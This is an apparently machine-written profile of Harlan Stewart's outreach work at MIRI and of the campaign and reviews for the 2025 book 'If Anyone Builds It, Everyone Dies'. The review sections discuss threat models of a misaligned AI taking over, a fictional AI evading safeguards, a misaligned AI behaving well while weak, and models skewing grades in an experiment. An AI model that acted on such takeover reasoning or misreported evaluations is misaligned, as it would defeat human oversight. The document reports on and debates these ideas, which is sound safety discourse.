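# Harlan Stewart's work in MIRI's public communications and the campaign for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

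## MIRI's turn to public communication and Stewart's newsletters, 2023–2024

Harlan Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which now lists him as Head of Outreach. For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on AI safety. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Its best-known effort is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Stewart joined in 2024, just as MIRI was moving from research to campaigning.

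The campaign warns that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at essentially every mental task. MIRI holds that nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than its makers, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what they intend. It expects a misaligned superintelligence to take control away from people and leave them nothing to live on, so that humanity dies out. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but MIRI argues that nobody would survive the first failure with superintelligence. People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

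### From research to a shutdown campaign

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It pursued several research programmes. In December 2020 Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the latest, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and the institute spent the next two years looking for another plan.

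MIRI turned to public communication in early 2023. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky (2023) responded in Time magazine on 29 March with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. He wanted governments to enforce it even at some risk of nuclear exchange, and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The article was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Gretta Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before she worked at MIRI, later said that nobody had foreseen how readers would take the line about airstrikes, and that she was comfortable calling its wording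 a mistake.

That October MIRI (2023) announced new leadership to go with the new focus. Malo Bourgon, who had long run its daily operations, became chief executive. Soares, who had led the institute, became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google who had since worked as a relationship counsellor, joined to run communications. In the discussion under the announcement, she said that ordinary people were far more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected. Its staff had spent years arguing with people in tech, who tended to dismiss the arguments, and had generalised too far from them.

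Bourgon gave MIRI's full reasoning in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience, and keep a portfolio of research, probably at lower priority than the other two. Until recently its leaders had thought such an agreement so hard to get that a technical solution seemed more likely. By 2023 they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, since the field had made little progress and, in their view, mostly worked on questions that didn't address the real difficulty. The strength of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them even more pessimistic. Politics had also started to look a little less hopeless. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear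 war, and majority leader Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed to him even less likely to work.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the update. Thiergart argued that MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run was in research, and that technical evidence aimed at government science advisers and decision-makers in the labs would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. On the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly, as special relativity did, so a field that looks stuck may not stay stuck. Another worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research made visible progress after the institute had tied its reputation to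 the problem's difficulty. A defender of the new strategy replied that MIRI should say what it believes and lose trust if it proves wrong, but granted that without the premise "we won't crack open alignment in time" the enthusiasm for government intervention would be much weaker. The strategy rests on that premise, and MIRI's evidence for it was largely its own failed research and its low opinion of other people's research.

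On 29 May 2024 Duleba published the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which set out MIRI's plan for communications under the heading "Shut it Down". Its objective is to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. In a footnote, Duleba adds that MIRI still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once people know how to do so safely. In the meantime, Duleba asked governments and labs for an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development if they later decide to.

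The main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they listen to, especially people with a background in national security, and then the general public, whose demands elected politicians want to satisfy. Duleba rejected frequent advice to be more diplomatic. She wrote that other organisations already offered a cautious message, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that a watered-down message would not persuade anyone to pass laws this drastic. She also listed what the team would leave to others, including protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. The team did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous and hoped to find another spokesperson. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who welcomed the document. In his newsletter, he congratulated MIRI on describing its position so directly and said he would try to write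 something as blunt.

### How Stewart came to MIRI

Stewart had come to the same subject through James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular account of the dangers of advanced AI. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), he recalled finding a copy in a used bookstore in late 2014. The arguments stunned him. He wondered why nobody was talking about the dangers, and then thought that someone should get more people to do so. He has a degree in applied mathematics from Texas State University, taught mathematics for a year, and then became a researcher at AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI may develop. His work there included a study of public attention to ChatGPT, measured by search volume, which AI Impacts published under the title "more popular than Taylor Swift".

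His largest project at AI Impacts was a survey of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, which made it the largest survey of its kind at that time. The paper credits Stewart as one of five equal contributors. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. On three questions that were more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

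The survey recorded opinion at one point in time. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and AI researchers are not necessarily skilled forecasters. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on some of the other answers. Respondents forecast the automation of all occupations decades later than the automation of all tasks. Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the method, Katja Grace replied that respondents who had given the topic little or no thought produced the same 5% median, which makes that explanation of the headline figure hard to defend. Her reply does not show that the respondents were good forecasters, and she did not claim that it did.

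The survey is good evidence that a large share of the field took extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence for MIRI's position. Asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose something slower than the current speed and about 38% something faster. Stewart is far more pessimistic than the median researcher he surveyed. Speaking for himself, he told Shapira in 2026 that he put the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 60 to 90%, and settled on 75% when Shapira pressed for one number. If it were built with current techniques, he thought the chance was probably over 90%. Most of his optimism came from the possibility that people would decide not to build it.

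Stewart had long thought that communication mattered. He told Shapira that he was "pretty excited" when MIRI announced its pivot to communications and policy, and that he wanted to get involved. MIRI hired him as a communications generalist in February 2024, a month after Bourgon's update. The communications team then consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of its work alone since 2014.

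### The newsletter returns

MIRI had not sent out a newsletter since July 2022. Stewart (2024) revived it with *April 2024 Newsletter*, in which he introduced himself and said that he would lead it alongside Bensinger. The issue described MIRI's change of strategy and current staff roles, announced a new team for technical governance (the study of how AI regulation and treaties could work in practice), and linked to two years of essays and interviews. It also advertised vacancies and gave notice of a possible fundraiser.

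The newsletter's readers were mostly people who already followed MIRI. This fit Duleba's strategy, in which a stranger would hear about AI risk on a talk show, look up MIRI, read something longer, and then subscribe to the newsletter to keep hearing about it. Later issues settled into a pattern of institute news followed by short notes on outside events, usually a few sentences and a link. Some items would have been difficult for newcomers, such as the July issue's summary of an exchange between Yudkowsky and the researcher John Wentworth about whether an AI would think in abstractions similar to human ones.

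MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was the most useful to an outsider. It covered events during the gap, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the European Union's AI Act in March 2024. It also reported that MIRI was closing the Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to build training data that would make AI models show more of their inner workings. A bounty of more than a million dollars had not attracted anyone who could build an organisation to produce the data.

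The next issue reported a bigger retreat from research. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory behind alignment, would leave at the end of the month because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to succeed in time. In the same issue, Stewart summarised the communications strategy, which he credited to Duleba. He also reported Bensinger's case against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race for superintelligence. Bensinger proposed an American-led alliance to halt the development of superintelligence instead. The item includes the sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", more than a year before the book of that name came out. The newsletter's tone was mostly neutral, with exceptions such as describing OpenAI's breakup of the team it had set up to solve alignment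 within four years as "extremely concerning".

Stewart published two corrections that year, each written in the first person and placed at the top of the issue. In May, citing a Politico article, he had written that some leading AI labs did not appear to be honouring voluntary agreements from the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A day later he added that he was "highly uncertain" whether the labs had made specific commitments, what those were, and whether anyone had broken them. He left the original sentence in the body of the issue, so a reader who skipped the note would see only the accusation. This was the more serious of the two errors because he had accused companies of breaking promises they may never have made.

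The July issue made a smaller mistake by presenting a Bloomberg interview with Yudkowsky as new. MIRI (2024) had also posted the original text on LessWrong, where a reader noted that the interview was a year old. The April issue had already listed a Bloomberg appearance, probably the same one, among past highlights. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) now opens with Stewart's admission of the error, dated five days after publication, and no longer includes the item.

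The MIRI blog's author page for Stewart lists the four issues from April to July. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which is not on that list, kept the same format and covered the California AI bill SB 1047 and a Google DeepMind AI system that had reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger signed issue 125 in March 2026 (MIRI, 2026), and by then the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. In June the institute added a separate news channel. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that the channel also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that people who have never thought about extinction risk will come for those topics and read the rest too.

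### Why 2024 looked quiet

MIRI published little in 2024, although it had just made communication a top priority. In its end-of-year update in December, MIRI (2024) restated the new strategy and wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments step in to suspend frontier research. It also reported reserves of about $16 million, enough for just over two years. A reader on LessWrong counted two technical papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky among the update's links, and asked whether that was the whole year's output.

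Stewart replied under MIRI's post that it was not, and conceded that the public output had been "quite small". He said MIRI had spent much of the year "revving up" by hiring people, starting new teams and moving to a larger office. Some of the work, such as talking to policymakers, produced nothing to link to. The communications team had mainly worked on "rock content" that it would announce later.

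Duleba's strategy distinguished "rock" content from "wave" content. Rock content is material that MIRI expects to stay useful for years, such as a website or a book. Wave content responds to the news, soon loses relevance, and appears mostly on social media and in the press. Each is meant to bring an audience to the other, since an interview sends people to the book and the book turns some of them into followers. Duleba had decided to start with rock content because she thought its benefits would last longest. She was considering projects including a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book.

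Stewart drew the same distinction that month in a second reply, under a post by the user Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum. He added that MIRI did some work in Washington, within the lobbying limits for a 501(c)(3), a type of American charity. He wrote that the effort of changing direction was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter from outside than 2023.

Stewart's colleague Howe supports this account of the year in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* and is franker about what went wrong. Howe reports that the new website missed its planned launch dates after trouble with web developers and changes of strategy. The writing was harder. MIRI's senior people knew how clever readers go astray in a technical argument, while the new writers had experience teaching mainstream audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba had concluded that this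 disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. Stewart mentions none of these problems in his replies, but those were short answers to strangers, and he may not have thought the problems were his to disclose.

His own work that year was mostly on the wave side. Besides writing the newsletter, he ran the press office with Duleba, arranging interviews, answering journalists' questions and putting documentary makers in touch with MIRI's spokespeople. He also wrote an internal digest of AI news about twice a week, began sharing it with allied organisations and experimented with a public version. Of the new staff, he put the most effort into X, formerly Twitter, and got the most traction there. Howe gives no audience figures for this work. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, and for 2025 they planned to publish on time even when they were not fully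 satisfied with the wording.

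## The 2025 campaign for the book and Stewart's part in it

The short book that Duleba had been considering became MIRI's main project in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares had worked on the text for more than a year, and MIRI (2025) wrote that its communications team had organised that year around the single goal of making the launch go well. Stewart was on that team, but very little of the campaign is credited to him by name.

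In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow modern AI rather than design its behaviour piece by piece. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in new situations. They argue that a system that becomes good at hard tasks comes to act as if it wants things, because success depends in large part on pursuing a goal past obstacles. Training only rewards results, so the system can end up with aims that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would come into conflict with people, and people would lose. Since this would happen no matter who built it, they conclude that development must stop everywhere. They limit the claim to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and they take no firm position on when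 someone might build superintelligence.

### The announcement and the preorder drive

MIRI announced the book on 15 May 2025, four months before Little, Brown and Company published it in the United States. Bensinger signed the announcement, *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025), for himself and the institute. He gave two immediate reasons why humanity was racing toward disaster: too few people knew of the danger, and some who did know were afraid of looking silly if they spoke about it. A bestseller might help with the first problem, and respected endorsers with the second. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares told LessWrong readers that MIRI was putting a lot of resources into the campaign and that he didn't know how many more chances there would be.

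Soares and Bensinger both asked for preorders above all. A preorder counts as a sale in the book's first week, so four months of orders would all count toward one week's ranking, and a place on a bestseller list brings in many more readers. Early orders also influence how many copies a publisher prints. Soares explained that the first printing would come in mid-June and the second in mid-July, and that the number of copies in stock would affect how hard shops promoted the book and how prominently they displayed it. Bensinger thought 10,000 preorders would probably put the book on a bestseller list and 20,000 almost certainly would. Soares, a little more cautious, wrote that 10,000 gave it a good chance, depending on the competition.

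Bulk orders would not help the book onto bestseller lists, because the people who compile the lists look for such orders and discount them. Soares at first wrote that bulk orders "in fact hurt", but softened the wording after a reader who had just ordered ten copies offered to cancel. Bourgon said in June that buying five or ten copies was generally fine, but that buying books purely to inflate the figures was a bad idea. Peter Barnett, a MIRI employee outside the communications team, wrote in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that orders of more than about 50 copies could be penalised, and asked people to buy only copies that someone would read.

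MIRI openly relied on the following it had built over twenty years, so the preorders would partly measure how well that community could organise. One LessWrong reader pointed out that if about 10,000 sales in a week were enough, the book could become a bestseller even if the title put off 99% of people. Another asked why anyone should wait until September if the threat was imminent. A MIRI employee answered that this was about as fast as a large publisher could move, and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people.

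People who preordered could also attend events with the authors. Soares began with a small question-and-answer session at LessOnline, a conference for LessWrong readers and related bloggers. Two larger events followed online. On 10 August he talked with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and on 4 September he and Yudkowsky took questions together. Buyers sent proof of purchase to get access, and late buyers could download a recording of the first event.

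### The endorsements

The first endorsers included the actor Stephen Fry, Urban, and Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit. In June Bourgon announced more surprising endorsers, including Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist who once chaired the Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials. Bourgon had passed copies to many of the endorsers himself. He also reported that many of the legislators, officials and staff he had spoken to in Washington declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

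Some endorsers recommended the book without accepting its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. MIRI's *Media Kit* includes his full statement. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told readers they didn't have to agree with the predictions or the prescriptions. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI". He had written in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, as a LessWrong reader pointed out.

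Another reader there objected to treating the endorsements as evidence at all, because MIRI could send the book to as many famous people as it liked and print only the favourable answers. Someone replied that employers learn something from job references even though the applicant chooses them. The critic thought this a poor comparison, because an applicant has to choose from a few people who know his work, while a publisher can approach many people who know little about the subject. The critic did concede that the endorsements were very weak evidence rather than none.

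One defender of the endorsements agreed that they had very little bearing on whether the book was right. He thought they mattered because others in AI safety had tried for years to get such endorsements without success, so what respectable people would say in public seemed to have changed. Someone from the campaign said that MIRI had not sent out very many copies and had mostly chosen people whose views on AI it did not know. Few had reacted badly, although some who never answered may have disliked the book. A count of copies sent and refusals would have made this reply much stronger. Personal connections also helped. Bernanke got his copy through another economist's son, who played board games every week with a friend of the campaign.

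The defenders' narrower claim holds up. The second problem Bensinger described was that people feared looking silly. A general who lends his name to a book with this title makes that fear a little less reasonable, even if he doubts the argument.

Soares had also quoted Bensinger praising the drafts, and a reader asked whether any informed sceptics had seen them, since MIRI's own staff already agreed with the book. Soares answered that the focus groups were mostly people who knew nothing about the subject, the book's intended audience, and that replies to informed sceptics would go online. He said he had quoted Bensinger only to show that LessWrong regulars might find something new in the book, and he edited the post to make that clear.

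### The cover and the advertisements

The American cover sets the title in large white capitals on black, with the authors' names nearly as prominent. Many LessWrong readers disliked it. One had assumed the book was self-published. Another thought the names were far too big for authors most book buyers had never heard of, and found the words "kill us all" hard to read against the red. The same reader argued that if a cover accounts for a fifth of a book's effect, MIRI should have been ready to spend well over $100,000 on it. A former graphic designer posted three alternatives, which someone else thought made the book look like fiction.

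Defenders of the cover compared it with those of serious bestsellers such as Madeleine Albright's *Fascism: A Warning*, which also has large plain lettering and no picture, and argued that a publisher as old as Little, Brown knew what it was doing. Critics replied that large companies often make bad design decisions and that they could see for themselves that this was one. The authors' side explained that many people have a say in a cover and that authors rarely have the last word. Nobody in the argument had tested the cover on ordinary buyers. One reader suggested doing so, since people who buy books in airports mattered more here than people who read LessWrong.

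MIRI invited the same community to help with the advertising. Duncan Sabien announced a design contest on MIRI's blog, with entries due by 10 August and up to four prizes of $1,000. MIRI would give one for a San Francisco billboard, one for an advertisement in the subways of Washington, New York or both, and one for anything else useful, such as a T-shirt or a trailer. It might also pay $200 for other usable work. The campaign had professional publicists and, according to one of its organisers, a healthy budget. Its files include a final billboard design for San Francisco and web advertisements for the news site Semafor.

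The contest led to a useful argument about what to promise in the advertisements. One entrant proposed a line saying that superintelligence was close. A member of the group choosing the advertisements asked for "may be close", because MIRI was much surer of what would happen than of when. The member argued that people who saw one part of the message proved wrong would dismiss the rest, and that too much confidence about dates could destroy the whole field's credibility by 2028. The entrant replied that advertising needs urgency, and that 20 people who wanted to act immediately were worth more than 100 who felt no hurry. MIRI's caution was sensible for an institute that hoped people would still be listening years later, but it weakened the urgency of the advertisements, and urgency is one of the simplest ways to get a stranger to buy a book.

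In August, a reader called niplav commented under Barnett's post, admitted being annoyed by the campaign's advertising, and asked whether the book would offer anything to someone who had already read both MIRI's work and its critics. Barnett said it was mainly for newcomers. He expected it to contain some clearer arguments and new framings, but did not know whether MIRI's established critics would find even the online material convincing.

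### The supplement and launch week

That material became a free website with a page for each chapter. It answers common questions, gives background left out of the book, and lets readers submit their own questions. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1*, for example, first lists questions that the chapter already covers, such as whether machines can become smarter than humans, and then addresses others. MIRI credits the supplement to "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team", presumably meaning Howe and Bensinger, and thanks its technical governance team for help with a draft treaty.

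The book came out on 16 September in the United States and two days later in Britain. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI asked supporters to buy copies that week, review the book on Amazon and Goodreads, and make videos or write essays about it without worrying about a polished publicity strategy. It also published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help find people to lead the groups, and perhaps to supply books. MIRI thanked Little, Brown; the publicity firm DEY; and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and helped build the website.

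Yudkowsky and Soares did the interviews. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, four days before publication, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist, and that someone eventually had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky in the New York Times and interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*. Soares went on *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Atlantic printed a long excerpt from the book's second chapter. On Bluesky, MIRI (2025) also publicised appearances on CNN and ABC and a 26 September event at a Washington bookshop with Jon Wolfsthal. Wolfsthal had advised the Obama White House on nuclear weapons and had endorsed the book.

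### What Stewart signed

The clearest evidence of Stewart's part in the campaign is issue 123 of the newsletter, dated 3 July 2025. He signed it with Bensinger, and the items have no separate bylines, so either of them could have written any line. They opened with the book, calling it MIRI's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". They asked readers to preorder, which they called "exceptionally helpful" without explaining why, and invited anyone with design skills to enter the advertising contest. They also gave details of the two online events, but had no date yet for the second.

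Stewart and Bensinger next listed six endorsers, Schneier, Spaulding, Shanahan, Wolfsthal, Bernanke and the biologist George Church, with a short description of each person's credentials but no quotations. They left out the actors and musicians. Four of the six had backgrounds in security, which suited a campaign aimed first at policymakers. They described the reception as "incredible" but did not mention that Shanahan doubted the book's main conclusion, and a subscriber could easily have taken his name as support for it. The last item about the book linked to an essay in which Soares argued that the time was right to speak the truth about the danger.

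The rest of the issue was ordinary institute news. Stewart and Bensinger introduced *The Problem*, MIRI's free explanation of the extinction risk, prepared separately from the book, and reported major updates to the institute's website. They linked to recent interviews, including one with Soares on Fox News, and to a research agenda and policy recommendations from the technical governance team. They also presented six essays from the new Single Author Series, in which MIRI's writers give their own views rather than the institute's. One was Stewart's criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

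Issue 124 did not appear until 2 December, so MIRI sent no numbered newsletter in the month of the launch. MIRI later admitted that it had let some things slide in the scramble. Stewart signed the December issue alone. He opened with a $6 million fundraiser, then reviewed the year and called the launch a success (MIRI, 2025). He cited the book's bestseller status, a series of broadcast interviews, and admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Bannon and Bernanke. In July he and Bensinger had used endorsers to show that serious people took the book seriously, but in this fundraising letter he used them to show how widely it had spread.

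The campaign's public credits list no other specific task for Stewart. The thanks for the supplement include him under "the rest of the MIRI communications team", and his MIRI staff profile mentions only "a variety of communications projects". Given his earlier work with the press and on X, he may have arranged interviews or written posts for the launch, but that is a guess. In 2026, while discussing an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Shapira, Stewart cited the book, a bestseller, in reply to Amodei's worry that alarming talk about AI would cause a backlash.

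## How the book and its campaign were received

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* placed eighth and seventh on the New York Times bestseller list shortly after it came out. The preorder drive seems to have helped. In March 2026 MIRI told supporters that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list, so the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI organised its existing readers. The ranking also only compares the book with others on sale that week, and MIRI's updates don't include the number of copies sold.

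The book also received attention that depended less on organised buying. The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible each named it one of the best books of 2025. By June 2026 MIRI listed editions in seven languages besides English, with German and Mandarin editions forthcoming. MIRI (2025) wrote that millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, but that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. In a LessWrong discussion, a MIRI employee conceded that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway AI that other researchers published in 2025, had so far had more visible impact. The employee was more hopeful about the book's future and was watching its continuing sales and its use in university courses.

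### Reviewers on the argument

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasted the physicist Max Tegmark's praise, "the most important book of the decade", with the New York Times review, which likened the book to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth was somewhere in between. The Times reviewer also complained that the book never defines superintelligence, but the AI safety writer Steven Adler pointed out that it does so on page 4. The blogger Scott Alexander found something useful in every review he had read, good or bad, except the one in the Times.

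The most detailed criticism came from people who already worried about AI but objected to MIRI's near-certainty and the policy it bases on that. Alexander's review, available in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), opens with this split. While awarding grants, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups with more impressive staff, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in the field, Alexander included, see perhaps a 5 to 30% chance of catastrophe and look for modest improvements, such as keeping companies honest and studying how AI forms goals. To MIRI, that is like putting on a hard hat before an asteroid hits. Alexander still recommended the book to general readers.

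Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, made the sharpest attack on the book's reasoning. She mainly criticized its treatment of fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argued that this follows only if AI changes abruptly, because with gradual progress researchers could learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. Yet the authors give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

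Collier also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to rethink their case for modern AI. They expect AI to have alien values partly because engineers grow it rather than design it. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected people to design AI by hand. Today's systems learn from human writing, which might bring their values closer to ours. Developers have also largely suppressed the open hostility of early chatbots like Microsoft's "Sydney", which the book uses as an example of AI going wrong. Collier agreed that such fixes may not work on much stronger systems, but found it unconvincing to discuss Sydney's hostility without mentioning them.

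Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AI in the book's disaster story can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms compared the situation to spotting an asteroid late, when people have one chance to deflect it however much they know about spacecraft. He thinks work on today's systems is useful but insufficient. People would learn something from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

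In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had described MIRI's view too strongly and that her wording about an intelligence explosion was inaccurate. She still held that the book's story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human abilities and the systems before it. Harms is right that a mistake can be fatal even when progress is slow, but that alone doesn't make the mistake nearly certain. People sometimes pass a test they can take only once, if they have practised on something similar enough. The book authors' confidence depends on weaker AI being too different from dangerous AI to provide that practice, and Harms himself said it was hard to call whether the first dangerous system will resemble current ones.

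The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made the same point in a short review on X. He thought the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align each slightly stronger generation. He also doubted that imperfect alignment must be catastrophic, since a cautious AI might prefer a bargain with people to the risk of a revolt. He thought a global halt was extremely unlikely and possibly harmful, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up and leave more competitors in the race if it resumed.

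In a long reply, Bensinger argued that a ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day still can't tell from the general's good behaviour while weak what he will do once a coup could succeed. He added that a cautious AI might decide that leaving people in charge was the riskier choice, and that an AI too weak to be dangerous would probably be too weak to solve alignment. He also objected to counting a proposal's unpopularity against it, because doing so can make predictions of its unpopularity come true.

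Bensinger also accused MacAskill of more or less asking governments to let the race happen. This was a misreading, and after others in the field objected, Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident. MacAskill answered that he wants the option to slow AI down and favours many partial measures together. He had put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10%. He granted that he had worded his remark on policy poorly, but thought nothing in the reply showed that only a global halt could make a real difference.

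Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, took a similar position in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He recommended the book to lay readers, but he expected many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives and wanted most effort to go into using them.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) found it implausible that people in the book's story do so little to protect themselves. The story's AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem when Kraus wrote. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, or cheaper models monitoring the stronger one, might block several of Sable's steps. These weak points count against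 the claim that people would lose whatever precautions they took, but they don't refute the book's thesis, because the story is only an illustration.

One critic has since reported evidence against his own main objection, which was that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When he reposted Changing Lanes' *Book Review* in 2026, he added an Anthropic experiment in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would bring the transcript's author "punishment", but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. He took this as a hint that models may be starting to want things. The result gives some support to that step of the argument, but the models seem to have wanted to spare someone else, which is hardly an alien purpose.

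### Reviewers on the book as persuasion

Other complaints would stand even if the book's thesis were true. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, agreed that AI companies must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe. He praised the authors' comparisons with evolution and their attack on developers' casual attitude to danger. But he found the prose "unbearably smug" and thought the book had too little on recent experiments and five misplaced pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. He also thought the authors had described their policies in the most shocking way possible. They want international monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, a ban on publishing research into stronger AI techniques, and a treaty that countries would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Hashim could see why people with their beliefs would want all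 this, but thought they had barely explained why lesser measures would fail.

Hashim also objected to the thesis, asking why humans have kept monkeys around if superior beings wipe out whatever gets in their way. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, so the example is not very reassuring. The same commenter pointed to the online supplement, which covers many of the topics Hashim found missing, though it only helps readers who look for it.

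Kelsey Piper made a related criticism in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She accepted that a superintelligence with its own aims could defeat humanity, and compared plans to contain one with five-year-olds plotting a cookie raid. But she thought the authors barely defended two assumptions they need. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions well and has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense. Piper was unsure both before and after reading the book whether people could shape an AI's wants. She still called the companies' plans "ludicrously dangerous" and saw no reason for a democracy to allow them. She largely shared the authors' alarm, but mostly for reasons she had not got from the book.

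MacAskill worried that the message could drive away potential allies. He had tried to persuade someone who took AI takeover seriously, and who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, to start funding the field. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time was a big factor. This was a single conversation from before the book came out, but it is a concrete example of how a blunt message can put off a potential funder.

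Expert reviews are a poor guide to how the book affects newcomers, its intended readers. Most of these reviewers already cared about AI risk and were guessing at other people's reactions, though Collier said she couldn't guess. A reader who had not thought much about the subject wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* after seeing LessWrong users wonder how newcomers would react. The book made that reader more worried but did not convince them.

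### Politicians

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, made the clearest political use of the book. He held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026. In late February he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, complaining that the country spends "almost nothing" on this compared with the trillions it spends on making AI more powerful. His announcement mentions the book, so he evidently found it useful in making his case, though he may have wanted such a law anyway. MIRI welcomed the bill but repeated that a domestic law is not enough without international coordination.

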